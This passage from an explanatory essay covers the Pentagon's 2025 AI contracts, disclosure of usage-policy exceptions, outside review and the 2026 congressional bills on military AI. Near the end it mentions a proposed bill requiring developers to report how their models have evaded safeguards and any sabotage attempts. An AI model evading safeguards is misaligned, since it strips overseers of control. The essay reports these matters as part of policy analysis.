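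The experiment is encouraging, but its 1,000 volunteers lacked a legislature's authority, and they were writing rules for a chatbot. To write rules for missile defense, they would have needed a lot of background information, some of it secret. Abiri wants public institutions to decide, and he doesn't think companies can solve the problem by consulting more people. He objects that the use of AI to pick bombing targets now depends on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

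### The contract papers

Much of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to many government records. It obtained more than 400 pages on the agreements, including later amendments.

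The papers describe a closer relationship than the companies' announcements suggested. Besides building prototypes, all four companies agreed to comment on the Department's AI strategy, brief it on their models, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of the next generation of AI. Google was also to brief the Department on how adversaries use AI. Khlaaf objected to the forecasts because a company that assesses the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest. The Department should still ask developers, who know their models best, but it should also ask someone who isn't selling the model.

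Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the papers cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because the companies had agreed to refine their models for uses that included "autonomous systems". That phrase alone is weak evidence. An autonomous system can be a drone that delivers blood, and a company can work on one without breaking a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Even so, someone who had read only the companies' public statements would probably not have expected to find the phrase in their contracts.

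The government redacted the parts that would have answered the hardest questions: OpenAI's section on oversight and the descriptions of items that the Pentagon added to its orders in later versions of the contracts. It cited military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality.

Readers also can't be sure that the released pages are the right ones. After the Pentagon disowned the page with the request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", an official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised The Intercept a full account of how it had been released by mistake, then stopped replying. The process was also slow. The Intercept's articles appeared 14 months into agreements due to last two years.

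The information a lawsuit makes public depends on what the parties need in court. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief swore in June 2026, in a case against xAI, that a government version of Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. This is one of the most detailed public statements about how the military uses a language model, and it came out because someone had sued the supplier.

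### Disclosure without a lawsuit

Publishing the government-specific policy would be the simplest improvement. The traveler's lawyer could then check whether a surveillance ban covers purchased data, whether it uses "shall" or "should", and who interprets it. OpenAI has already published several paragraphs of its agreement, so the Department can evidently tolerate some disclosure. The need for secrecy would still justify leaving out a term that reveals a capability, such as permission to use a model against a particular kind of missile. The published policy also wouldn't show how anyone applied it to the officer's search.

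A developer could also list its exceptions by category. The line "autonomous weapons: exception for defense against incoming missiles" would have prevented much of the argument over what Amodei said in December 2025. The list might also include how often an agency had used each exception. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Congress such a count for its searches of American location data, and the figure, five, revealed no operation. Other counts might reveal more, for instance if the count for hostage rescue went from zero to one on the day a hostage came home. The agency could report those once a year. A bigger danger is that the categories become too broad to be informative. "Foreign intelligence" could cover both the officer's narrow search and her colleague's year-long one. Listing each exception under the ban it relaxes would make it harder to use such broad categories.

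Giving notice of changes to usage rules takes almost no effort. If Anthropic had published a notice with the old and new wording and the date of the change, outsiders would not have had to guess when its government terms began to allow offensive cyber operations. If the wording is secret, the developer could still announce that it had loosened a restriction on weapons or surveillance. It might have to wait a few months, since announcing a new exception the week before a raid could warn the target.

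Congressional committees can see whole contracts and secret exceptions that the public can't. A December 2023 law requires the Department to tell the defense committees within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 added a provision on autonomous weapons waivers, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Congress could require the same notice when a developer's restriction changes. But committee members depend on what the Department gives them, and they often can't talk about it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers. Secrecy rules stopped him from explaining, and the public didn't find out until Snowden's leak.

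An outside reviewer with a security clearance could read the actual requests and check whether two agencies with similar cases got similar answers, which no outsider can do now. The reviewer could then publish a short finding without the details. This would require complete logs and a reviewer who is allowed to read them, unlike the law firm that helped Microsoft investigate its Israeli customer.

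Random checks are more likely to catch repeated abuse than a single case. Suppose an agency ran 10,000 searches in a year and a reviewer read 200 of them at random. If 100 searches had broken the rules, the reviewer would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one had, the chance would be 2%. The reviewer should therefore also read every search that follows more than a set number of people, such as 1,000.

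The public would have to trust the reviewer's word, so it matters who can fire the reviewer. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret counterterrorism programs, and left it without a quorum. A reviewer hired by the Department would be even easier to remove, and one paid by the developer would have little reason to embarrass it. Congress could appoint someone for a fixed term, but it would have to pass a law to do so.

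### The bills of 2026

Several senators proposed limits on military AI in 2026, mostly in separate bills that they hoped to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act consists almost entirely of prohibitions. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes some command decisions as "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". The bill would stop the Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor or track people in the United States in certain ways, or to kill without appropriate human judgment.

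Slotkin would let the secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon makes no more errors than a human operator. A bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if a person supervises them continuously and Congress is notified and doesn't object. Both proposals combine written restrictions with exceptions on request. The official who grants the exception works for an elected president, which answers Michael's complaint about companies, and the Coons and Reed bill also gives Congress a say. But 90 seconds would be too little time for the secretary to decide, as it was for Amodei, so any exception for missile defense would have to be granted in advance.

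Adam Schiff's bill deals most directly with who answers for a mistake. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which he introduced on June 8, would require a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks, according to Just Security. After a strike like the one at Minab, investigators would at least know which commander was accountable. A bill by Mark Kelly would preserve records of targeting decisions, and one by Kirsten Gillibrand would require audits of the riskiest uses. Gillibrand's bill would also let the Department delay telling Congress about some uses when immediate notice could endanger national security, and without a firm deadline, that delay can easily become permanent.

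The Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of these bills into its draft of the defense act, which it finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. It would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so a future secretary could not drop it by memo. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

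The committee kept Slotkin's three prohibitions and removed her waiver, so its draft is stricter than her bill on weapons. It is weaker on domestic surveillance, where the Arms Control Association found its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. So the officer's lawyers would probably still have to work out for themselves whether her search was allowed.

None of the bills does much about AI that finds and recommends targets for a person to approve. Hitting 2,000 targets in 96 hours works out to about one every three minutes. Many officers share that work, and Grok may have done only a small part of it. But a commander who approves a target after reading for a minute is formally accountable for it and may not have had time to notice an error. The bills don't specify how much time or information she should have. Just Security also complains that none of them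 systematically requires the military to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before using it.

The House's version of the defense act has fewer limits. It would create a program for reporting AI failures and weaknesses and require the Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons, including rules on human responsibility and record keeping. The Department would write those rules itself. ARI complained that the House's draft did nothing to strengthen requirements for human control.

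In October Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, how their models have evaded safeguards, and whether anyone has tried to sabotage the models. According to Vincent, the companies would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as a theft, and would have to certify every 90 days that their information was still correct. The bill would help address the D.C. Circuit's worry that a supplier might change a model without the Department knowing, but the developer, Congress and the public would learn nothing from it about what the Department does with the model.

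Of all these proposals, the limits in the defense act have the best chance of becoming law soon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved the Senate's. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8. It also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests, so members will vote on these together with any AI limits it contains. The Senate committee's limits will bind the Defense Department only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.
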